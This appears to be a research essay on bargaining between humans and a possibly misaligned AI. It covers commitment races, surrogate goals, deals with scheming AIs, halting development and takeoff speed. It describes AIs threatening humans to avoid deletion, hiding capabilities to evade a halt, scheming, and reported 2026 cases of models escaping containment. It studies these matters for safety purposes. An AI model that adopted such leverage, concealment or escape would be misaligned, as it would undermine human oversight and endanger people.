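This criticism applies more to Dutta's result than to Ellingsen and Miettinen's, because Dutta assumes an equilibrium. Ellingsen and Miettinen reach their result mostly by ruling out strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeating the process with those that remain. Their players need to trust each other's rationality but don't need to know each other's plans.

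*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligence has no need to hurry. It has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, but it can choose when to look, so it has time to think. Its commitment can also include mild penalties that keep a small clash from becoming a disaster. Suppose each side wants 51 per cent of a pie and would allow the other only 49. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus another half a per cent of the pie for every percentage point its own share falls below 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, and only 6 per cent of the pie is lost.

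An update of 16 April 2025 describes a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had locked itself in without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged an opponent that didn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, those that lock themselves in blindly win after all, which restarts the race. The update still defends the mild penalties as a way to limit the damage when two commitments overlap slightly.

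The original argument is about superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that learn of each other's commitments by simulating each other. According to the same post, a superintelligence facing only humanity would just take what it wanted. An AI in the middle range couldn't take what it wanted, and it would have limited time to think because humans might retrain it or shut it down before it finished.

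### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Conditional commitments could in principle prevent collisions. An AI might bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other side is bound by the same rule. In the example of two AIs that each demand 60 per cent, each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent known to withdraw in this situation invites high demands. So both AIs might prefer to keep their unconditional commitments.

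Agents must also be able to trust what they read in each other's programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that language-model agents have shown both cooperative and deceptive behaviour in games where they can inspect each other's code.

An AI can't inspect a government's intentions in this way, but it can make its commitment depend on something humans visibly do. For example, it could promise to hand over control of a power station on the day a law protecting the AI from deletion comes into force. Promises to exchange one visible act for another don't require either side to know the other's intentions. They help much less when the dispute is about what each side would do in a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

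### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what would be fair. They reduce the harm a conflict would do, but commit to bargaining as if the harm were unchanged.

One way to do this is with a renegotiation program, which makes its usual demands but proposes a less destructive outcome if those demands would lead to a conflict with another renegotiation program. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80, and their original programs would end with one of them setting off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, both would still try to seize power, but neither would use the device.

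Some safe Pareto improvements can do better than this. The Center cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. If the AI and humans in the middle case both demanded 0.6, a conflict would leave each with 0.3, but such an improvement would leave each with at least the 0.4 it would get by conceding.

An agent may be tempted to demand more if it expects conflict to be less harmful. The other side will join an arrangement that makes conflict less harmful only if it believes that joining won't raise the agent's demands. Two AIs might prove this by showing each other what their programs would have demanded without the arrangement. A government has no way to show this, and its negotiators could hardly promise to bargain as if they feared conflict as much as before.

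Suppose the AI and the governments agreed that the AI would never attack hospitals or water systems, and that this halved humans' losses from a conflict, from 0.2 to 0.1. The most that humans would concede would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, and an even division of the range would give the AI 0.45 instead of 0.5. Unless the AI could trust humans to bargain as if nothing had changed, the agreement would weaken its bargaining position, so it might refuse.

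Ordinary arms control could avoid this problem. If humans gave up a comparable weapon, so that the AI's loss from a conflict also fell to 0.1, the range would run from 0.4 to 0.6 and an even division would still give each side 0.5. With q at 0.7, the expected loss from a commitment race would be about 0.1 instead of 0.2. Neither side would have to prove what it would otherwise have demanded, but each would need a way to check that the other had given up its weapon. A side with less to lose from a conflict might also take more risks.

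### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is another kind of safe Pareto improvement, meant to redirect threats towards something harmless. Someone who employs an AI agent can make it care as much about a harmless event, such as a stranger burning $100 of their own money, as about the stranger spending $100 to hurt its employer. A blackmailer can then threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success as before. If the agent refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the employer isn't harmed.

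Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant or to burn the money it would have spent spreading them. A model with a perfect surrogate goal would give in to both threats equally often.

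The researchers compared four methods. The first and simplest was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second was to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of the desired behaviour. The third used separate queries to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The model that gave the final response saw only the ordinary threat, so knowing that no real harm would follow couldn't influence it. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step.

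Fine-tuning made the models' responses to the two threats most alike. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did far worse. The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 per cent when models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 per cent when they didn't.

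The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time the study appeared, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Some models at first gave in to no threats, or gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers adjusted the prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour. The more important limitation is that the threats were part of a written scenario, so no blackmailer had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or whether to threaten it instead of the original one.

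People can't make themselves care about burning money as much as about their own safety, but they could let an AI agent with that surrogate goal negotiate for them. The threatening AI would have to believe that the people wouldn't overrule their agent, even though they would have every reason to overrule it, since a surrogate threat can't hurt them. To make the surrogate goal credible, governments would have to give the agent real authority to hand over whatever the other AI demanded, which they might be very reluctant to do in the middle of a dispute with an AI.

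It would be easier to give a surrogate goal to the AI on the other side. Its developers could train it to care about some harmless event as much as about its own deletion. Humans could then threaten to cause that event instead of deleting the AI, without risking the loss of a valuable system. Humans would still have to trust that the training had worked, and the AI would have to expect them to use the substitute threat. They would have little reason to use it if they would lose nothing by deleting the AI.

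Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before they make any other bargaining commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that developers trying to keep an AI under control could accidentally rule out surrogate goals by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. In a dispute with humans, this exception would be risky because the AI would have a reason to make sure it couldn't consult them.

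## What humans can commit to, and when

Humans could also bind themselves before the AI does. In the middle case, a binding human demand would leave the AI with 0.3 of everything at stake instead of the 0.5 it would get from an even split. Humans could commit to refusing threats, rewarding an AI that cooperates, or halting AI development at a stated point. In each case, someone must have the power to make the commitment, something must hold them to it later, and the AI must learn of it before it commits itself.

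### Refusing threats

A company could adopt a rule against conceding to an AI that threatens it, and a legislature could make such a rule law. An AI could learn of the rule from the published text, the news or its training data, but it might still expect people to break it. Suppose the AI in the middle case threatens a conflict unless it gets 0.6. Humans keep 0.4 if they give in and can expect 0.3 if they fight, so once threatened, they would do better to make an exception.

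One remedy is a public promise, which gives a leader a reason not to back down if voters or other governments would punish breaking it. But according to *Demonstrating Restraint*, it is unclear whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained by it. They might also forgive a government that broke its no-concessions rule to end a national blackout.

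The AI could also look for the weakest target. If it can threaten ten companies separately and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one gives in. A law could make the decision for the companies, but only within one country.

Humans can make refusal more believable by preparing for the threatened harm. If spare generators and offline backups cut their losses from conflict from 0.2 to 0.05, fighting would leave them with 0.45, and they would refuse the demand for 0.6 even without a rule. The AI could see the generators, so it wouldn't have to guess whether humans would refuse.

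### Cooperation compared with a gamble on conflict

An AI might prefer fighting to anything humans would normally concede. Steve Omohundro argues that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that such drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. This AI is less likely to win, and it also has less reason to try, because it must compare what it would get by cooperating with a gamble on conflict.

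Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of taking everything and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, it prefers any guaranteed share above 30 per cent to the gamble. If it loses nothing by fighting, 30 per cent is the lower end of the bargaining range.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the resources would satisfy all the AI's wants, and that smaller amounts would satisfy them in proportion. For this AI, taking everything is no better than getting 1 per cent. The gamble gives it a 30 per cent chance of full satisfaction, so it prefers any guaranteed share above 0.3 per cent. Humans can secure its cooperation with a hundredth of the share the other AI would require.

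Both figures are for an AI that trusts humans completely. Humans have to offer more to an AI that doubts them. The table shows the share an offer must exceed, assuming a cooperating AI gives up its chance of winning and gets nothing if humans break their promise.

| Chance that humans keep their promise, in the AI's view | AI that values resources linearly | AI satisfied by 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
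| 100% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 25% | No offer works | No offer works |

An offer can work only if the AI thinks humans are more likely to keep their promise than it is to win. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that humans would keep their promise. Humans therefore need less trust from the AI if they make their offer early, while its chances of winning are still poor.

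If robustly safe AIs prove infeasible, Shulman suggests building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. Humans could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially threatening AI would get from cooperation and from successful aggression. The first suggestion may be hard to follow, since developers who can't make an AI safe may also be unable to choose how easily satisfied it is.

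An AI's choice also depends on what happens to it if it fights and loses. If it expects to be deleted whatever it does, even a 1 per cent chance of winning makes fighting worthwhile. But leniency after a failed attempt makes fighting more attractive. If humans would leave the linear AI a tenth of the resources after it lost, fighting would be worth 0.37 to it instead of 0.3. A promise of good treatment therefore works best if it depends on the AI not having attacked.

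### Deals with early misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* turns this idea into a practical proposal. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its goals and waits for a chance to pursue them. An early schemer has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it expects more capable successors to replace it. Those successors may not share its goals. It could secretly help one of them take over and hope for a reward, but it can't negotiate with an AI that doesn't exist yet, whereas humans can make it an offer now.

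Humans would pay the AI to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, and report security flaws or the signals that copies of a model use to collude. The developer would give a foundation money earmarked for that AI's interests, and trustees would decide with the AI how to use it. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The developer would train the AI on documents describing the deal so that it knew about it in other conversations.

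Such a deal could benefit even an AI that always wants more resources. Suppose a later AI has a 30 per cent chance of taking over, and the early AI's help would reduce this to 20 per cent. If the early AI refuses, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting everything. Humans offer it 3 per cent of all resources if they stay in control, and it thinks they are 50 per cent likely to keep their promise. It accepts because the offer is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.03, or 1.2 per cent, which is more than the 1 per cent it expects from refusing. Humans can expect to keep about 78 per cent of the resources if they keep their promise, compared with 70 per cent without the deal. With the same trust, the linear AI in the earlier example would have wanted 60 per cent.

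The payment could also make the AI's own promises more believable, including those that people can't check immediately. Redwood Research expects the deal to encourage the AI to keep its promises, because the AI would have a stake in a future where humans remained in control.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment that involved a real payment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection directly to Fish. The experiment is therefore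 weak evidence that payment works, though it does provide an example of humans keeping a promise to an AI.

### Why an AI might turn the offer down

Redwood considers humans' limited credibility the main obstacle to deals with AIs. Developers often put AIs in simulated situations without telling them, so an AI might mistake a real offer for another test. They also train models on invented facts, so documents about a deal wouldn't prove that it existed. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing their misalignment.

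Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed formal honesty policies for AI companies. Companies would mark real offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate AIs they had deceived during safety evaluations. Using the tag falsely even once could destroy its credibility. A complete ban on lying to AIs would rule out many current methods of training and testing them.

Negotiation is riskier for the AI than for humans. People remember what the AI reveals, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. If it admits to scheming and the talks then fail, its developers can retrain it anyway. Redwood therefore wants companies to promise compensation for the admission itself. It also recommends paying an AI immediately whenever it can demonstrate better behaviour at once, which would build a record of kept promises.

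Even an honest company may lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. It can promise its own money and computing power, but not a share of the world's future resources or legal protection from a later government. Officials might see private talks with a misaligned AI as a threat to national security and stop them. A government could offer more, but it couldn't make commitments on behalf of other countries.

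These promises become even weaker over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a "type shift" problem between states, in which the people in charge change and their aims change too. An AI waiting for payment would face the same problem, because it would depend on future officials and executives. The paper also describes a "power shift" problem. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that looks large today may look trivial later. A billion-dollar penalty for breaking a promise might then deter nobody, and a billion-dollar reward might buy the AI little influence. The AI might prefer a percentage to a fixed sum, but a company has even less authority to promise that.

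The law is another obstacle. AIs aren't legal persons, so they can't own the payment or sue if it doesn't arrive. The trustees of Redwood's foundation could get round this by making contracts on the AI's behalf. The AI would then mostly have to trust the trustees instead of the developer. Redwood admits that binding the trustees legally might be hard, and suggests choosing people who care about the task. Salib would let AIs own property and make contracts themselves, as corporations already do without being conscious. Pan thinks such rights would make deals easier to enforce but aren't strictly necessary.

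Small deals avoid several of these problems. A company could pay for a security flaw as soon as its engineers confirmed it, without promising anything about the distant future. But rewards can encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. *Transformer* gives the example of offering $5,000 for each piece of verifiable evidence of past scheming. That offer could lead a model to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

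### Halting development

A company could commit to stop training at a stated level of capability, several companies could agree to stop together, or a government could require them to stop. Mohseni analyses halting with a two-period model. In the first period, humans and an AI reach an agreement. Humans can then halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI, which preserves the agreed terms. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again after the balance of power has shifted.

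Suppose the first agreement gives each side 2 units a year. A more capable AI would raise the total to 40 units, but humans expect to get only 1 because the AI would be in a stronger position. The AI can't make a promise to leave them more that they would believe, so they halt development and both sides stay at 2. If the AI could have bound itself in the first period to leave humans 4 units later, humans would have let development continue, and the AI would have had 36.

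In Mohseni's model, humans who would halt at one level of AI independence would also halt at any higher level. The same is true of the AI's bargaining power and of how much humans would lose in a conflict. If the AI can commit in the first period to a later division, humans never halt when continuing could have left both sides better off. Enough alignment has a similar effect, because humans then have less to fear from a stronger AI.

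Humans could also use the halt as a first-mover commitment. In the example, they might bind themselves to stop development unless the AI guaranteed them 30 units. The AI would do better to accept, since it would keep 10 units instead of 2. But this requires an AI that can make a binding guarantee, which today's systems mostly can't. Mohseni warns that the guarantee would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it. Its terms would also depend on bargaining power at the time, so humans should seek it while they still have leverage.

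In the model, humans are a single party that halts whenever halting is in its interest. In reality, a company might profit by continuing while everyone else bore most of the risk. It could promise to stop at a certain point and still have strong commercial reasons to continue when it got there. A law or an agreement with other developers would have to change those incentives.

Humans also have to know when the AI has reached the stated point. In a separate result, Mohseni shows that a highly capable AI may hide its abilities if it expects humans to halt it. Let V be the value to the AI of continuing and η the probability that an evaluation detects the concealment. The AI does better by hiding when it gives up less than (1 − η)V to do so. If V is 100 and evaluations detect four attempts in five, the AI hides whenever it would give up less than 20. Mohseni derives this for cases where highly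 capable AIs are uncommon enough that humans wouldn't halt development by default.

An aligned AI that valued continuing would have the same incentive to hide its abilities, so hiding them doesn't prove that an AI is misaligned. A commitment to halt can therefore make it harder for humans to tell when to halt. Humans could weaken the incentive by combining the halt with a reward for an AI that revealed its abilities.

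### Pauses and proposals in 2026

Events in 2026 give some idea of how firmly humans can bind themselves to stop. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded in part by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing needed for the monitored activity by roughly 20 per cent.

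These measures took OpenAI time and money, so they are better evidence than a statement of concern. But the company chose to pause after the incident and set its own conditions for resuming. It had not committed beforehand to a two-week halt.

OpenAI had, however, set a capability threshold in advance. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach this level. The company responded by strengthening its safeguards for release, but it didn't abandon the model.

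Under the August measures, staff were also "expected to pause the activity" if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. On 20 September, a research model exploited a gap in the network filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an external chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

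OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central halt system called Control Room. According to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the system stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room itself fails, research jobs using frontier models stop too.

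This last feature resembles a commitment device, because researchers can't keep a frontier model running by disabling the halt system. Monitoring also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. But OpenAI designed these rules and can change them, and in most other situations it still decides whether to order a halt. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research.

A single company's pause doesn't bind its competitors. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies may also face legal trouble if they slow down together. In September, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman backed Anthropic CEO Dario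 Amodei's call to slow development, and TechSpot reported that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

An AI that judged humans by these events could reasonably expect OpenAI to stop some of its work for days or weeks after a serious incident, but it would have much less reason to expect the whole industry to stop at a capability level set in advance.

Two proposals from November would go further. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*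 (2026) that perplexity is easy to game. If he is right, a company could stay within a limit on paper while building a much more capable model.

Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) relies on legislation. It includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already argued that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough.

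The table separates what companies have done from what they have only proposed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses in August and September | Over | Decisions by OpenAI |
| Control Room | In force | OpenAI's own policy |
| Safety review before a model moves from research to staff use or release | In force | OpenAI's own policy |
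| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Proposed | An agreement that companies have yet to make |
| Waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Proposed | A law that legislators have yet to pass |

A legal waiting period would be harder to abandon than a company's own policy, and it would also apply to competitors in the same country. It would give people time to negotiate with one model before that model helped build a stronger one. But a wait of 60 to 90 days would only delay the next model. To threaten a halt credibly, humans would also need the power to extend the wait if the AI refused their terms, and the AI would have to believe they would use that power.

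## How long the middle range would last as AI grows stronger

The window is the calendar time that the balance of power spends in the middle range. Its length determines whether humans would have time to pass a law or verify an AI's commitment before the AI no longer had any reason to bargain. A wait of 60 to 90 days before the next model would matter a great deal if AI passed through the middle range in four months, but much less if it took ten years to do so.

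### Where the middle range begins and ends

The middle range begins where an AI's commitment becomes believable enough to be worth making. If every disbelieved commitment led to a conflict, that would happen when credibility (q) passed one half.

The upper edge is the point at which the AI can win with so little loss that a commitment adds little. For an AI that is sure to win, a successful commitment is worth half of what it would lose by fighting. If a gain below 5 per cent of everything at stake counts as small, this AI reaches the upper edge when its loss from fighting (c_A) falls below 10 per cent.

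A benchmark measures what a model can do on a fixed set of tasks, so its scores can't mark either edge of the middle range. Suppose one copy of a model answers questions in a chat window, and its developer can delete it at any time. Another copy runs a national power grid and has hidden copies of itself on computers abroad. Both would get the same scores, but only the one running the grid may have passed the lower edge. The upper edge depends on things like how much of the AI's chip supply would survive a war, which a test of the model can't show.

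Goldstein sees no obvious way to convert the percentage of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly into a chance of winning a war (p). A war with AI might be mostly about control of computer networks. Chemical and biological weapons might not harm machines, and an AI might make decisions within nanoseconds.

An AI could cross an edge of the middle range without becoming more capable. If a thief copied the AI's weights to servers that its developer couldn't reach, the AI's threats could become much more believable within hours. A fully automated chip factory would also reduce what the AI stood to lose from a war.

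### A simple estimate

The chance of winning doesn't fix either edge, but it is the easiest part of relative power to put on a calendar. Let R be the AI's power divided by that of humans. Economists who study conflict often use a formula of this form:

p = R^m / (1 + R^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive a small lead in power is in a conflict. An AI with twice the power of humans (R = 2) has a 67 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 94 per cent chance if m is 4. The exponent might be low in a long war of attrition and high in a contest where the slightly better hacker gets into every system first.

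According to the formula, R^m equals the odds of an AI victory, p / (1 − p). As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase that takes 6.34 doublings. Each doubling of R doubles the odds m times, so R has to double 6.34/m times.

| How fast R doubles | Months from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 if m = 1 | If m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 38 | 9.5 |
| Every month | 6.3 | 1.6 |
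| In 6 months at first, then 20 per cent faster each time | 23 | 9 |
| In 6 months at first, then 20 per cent slower each time | 65 | 10 |

In the third row, each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, so the first takes 6 months, the second 4.8 and the third 3.8. In the fourth row, each takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. The change of pace makes a large difference when m is 1, but hardly any when m is 4, because R then has to double only about one and a half times.

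These figures are illustrations. The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 are arbitrary, and other limits change the answer a lot. With a doubling every 6 months and m at 1, going from 0.2 to 0.8 takes 24 months. Going from 0.02 to 0.98, the chances given earlier for the weak and dominant AIs, takes 67 months. Nobody knows m for a conflict between an AI and humans, and a fourfold error in m changes the result as much as a fourfold error in the doubling time.

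The larger problem is that relying on p can misplace both edges of the middle range, as with the weak AI that could start a pandemic and the dominant AI that still needed people to make its chips.

### How fast AI is improving

There are no published measurements of R. The evidence concerns how capable AI systems are and how much they speed up AI research.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs for them. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI-forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the recent doubling time at about four months. If R doubled that fast, the window in the simple estimate would last 25 months for m = 1. But an AI that can do a coding task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as powerful. The measurements may also end soon, because building longer tasks and timing people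 on them costs far more.

The AI Futures Project also models takeoff, beginning with an "automated coder" that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI project. The model ends with superintelligence, meaning AI whose lead over the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Much depends on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of the simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last.

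Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30 per cent chance that the whole takeoff lasts less than a year and a 60 per cent chance that it lasts less than three. With his parameters, the model gives only 26 and 43 per cent, mainly because it leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. If the middle range fell entirely between the automated coder and superintelligence, it would have at least a 30 per cent chance of lasting less than a year. However, it could start earlier, because an AI might make believable threats before it could replace every programmer, or end later, because a superintelligence might still depend on factories that people run.

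Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought have modelled how fast AI could improve itself without additional computing power. According to the AI Futures Project, their model relies mainly on how much more efficiently newer systems reach the same performance. It therefore measures software progress, which could be very fast while the AI's control over anything outside its data centres stayed the same.

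Kokotajlo, who worked out the idea of commitment races, is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability, because the project now includes the time needed to train a model before a software improvement takes effect. Its forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any deliberate slowdown.

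METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gave a later date, using a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median estimate for when AI would do more than 99 per cent of AI research was late 2032.

METR's more recent evidence suggests a faster pace. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build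 their own successors, less than a year away. If power grew in step with capability, a doubling of R that used to take a year would now take six months, and the window for m = 1 would shrink from 76 months to 38.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running finished models. Even if agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.85 times as fast.

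In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A few weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave recursive self-improvement much of the credit for the company's recent gains and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Both accounts could be true if further progress is getting harder and AI's help has offset the added difficulty. The difference could also reflect changes in the weeks between them.

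The companies' figures suggest that R could grow faster than it would have a few years ago. But we can't calculate R's doubling time from them, because they measure research or capability, while R compares everything an AI could use in a conflict with everything humans could use, including AI.

### Why the window could be very short

A fast takeoff could leave almost no time between when deals are unnecessary and when they are insufficient. At first, a company's safeguards might be good enough that a scheming model does all the work the company wants and can't do serious harm, so the company has little reason to offer it a deal for cooperating. A few weeks later, the model's successor might be so capable that it has a good chance of taking over, and nothing the company could credibly promise would be worth as much to it as that chance.

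The same could happen with threats. Humans could safely ignore the first model's threats because they could shut it down, and the second model might not need to make any. If R doubles every month and m is 4, the window in the simple estimate lasts about seven weeks. An AI could plan and make a commitment in that time, but it would hardly be enough for several governments to agree on a reply.

Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects "improve drastically" once it can fully automate AI research. An AI that can do this tends to have the abilities needed to plan a takeover too. Automating the research would also give AI systems more power and leave people with less oversight of them. This could make an AI's commitments more believable, since people who no longer did the research themselves might be unable to retrain the AI's successors or check their goals.

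Redwood Research illustrates the change with a story set in 2028. In March, a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q can do all of a company's software engineering. It finds security flaws in its data centre, but no way to use them that seems worth the risk of getting caught. In December, the company deploys CoCo-R, which can automate all AI research, and this eventually leads to a takeover. The dates are fictional, but nine months would be close to the simple estimate for a six-month doubling time and m = 4.

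A fast shift in power could also start a war before the shift was complete. Goldstein points out that the side losing power may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, and that the rising side may anticipate this and strike first. First-mover commitments make the problem worse, as a two-round example shows.

Suppose the AI and humans divide resources worth 1 now and another 1 later. A war now would destroy 20 per cent of the total and give the winner the rest. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 90 per cent chance later. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.12, to humans.

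If humans wait, the AI can offer them at most everything in the current round, worth 1, and it can't make a believable promise about the later round. If they expect the AI to commit first in the later round, they can count on only their war payoff then, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Their total would be at most 1.08, which is less than they would get by fighting now. If they instead expected an even split of the later bargaining range, they would get 0.18 in the later round and up to 1.18 in total, and both sides could find a deal today that they preferred to war. The expectation that the AI will commit first once it is stronger is therefore enough to cause a war while it is still weak.

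A smaller shift would leave more room for agreement. If the AI's chance rose only to 60 per cent, humans could count on 0.32 later even if it committed first, so they would accept any deal that gave them at least 0.8 now. Goldstein cites work in which Fearon argues that when power shifts continuously, rational parties may be able to keep adjusting the terms and avoid war. Sudden shifts are harder to handle, and they also leave the weakening side less time to find allies or come to terms. The political scientist Jack Levy gives Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 as one example of a sudden shift that made war more likely.

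Goldstein expects AI to become more powerful partly through predictable gains from more data and computing power, and partly through recursive self-improvement and abilities that appear suddenly. If most of the gains are sudden, p could jump across the middle range from one model to the next, and a smooth curve like the one in the simple estimate would be misleading.

### What could keep the window open longer

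Software can improve much faster than anyone can build a chip factory, a power station or a mine. An AI might therefore become sure to win a war years before it could win one without heavy losses. Suppose such an AI would lose 30 per cent of everything at stake by fighting, mostly because people would stop supplying chips and repairs. If robots took over this work fast enough to halve the loss every three years, the loss would fall to 10 per cent after about four years and nine months. The AI would stay in the middle range throughout, even though p had stopped changing.

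The robots might come sooner. The AI Futures Project doesn't model automated hardware research or an unprecedented speed-up in chip production during takeoff. One of its forecasters thinks including them would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely. If AI also designed and built the robots, the loss might halve every six months instead of every three years, and the AI would reach the upper edge of the middle range in less than ten months.

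The AI's dependence on humans would also protect some people for longer than others. In Mohseni's example, a small group controls something the AI needs, such as advanced chips. Even if the AI cares nothing for the group, its members can remain better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of humans. Everyone else depends much earlier on the AI's goodwill or on how the group treats them. Governments without their own chip factories could lose their chance to bargain while a few other countries still had theirs.

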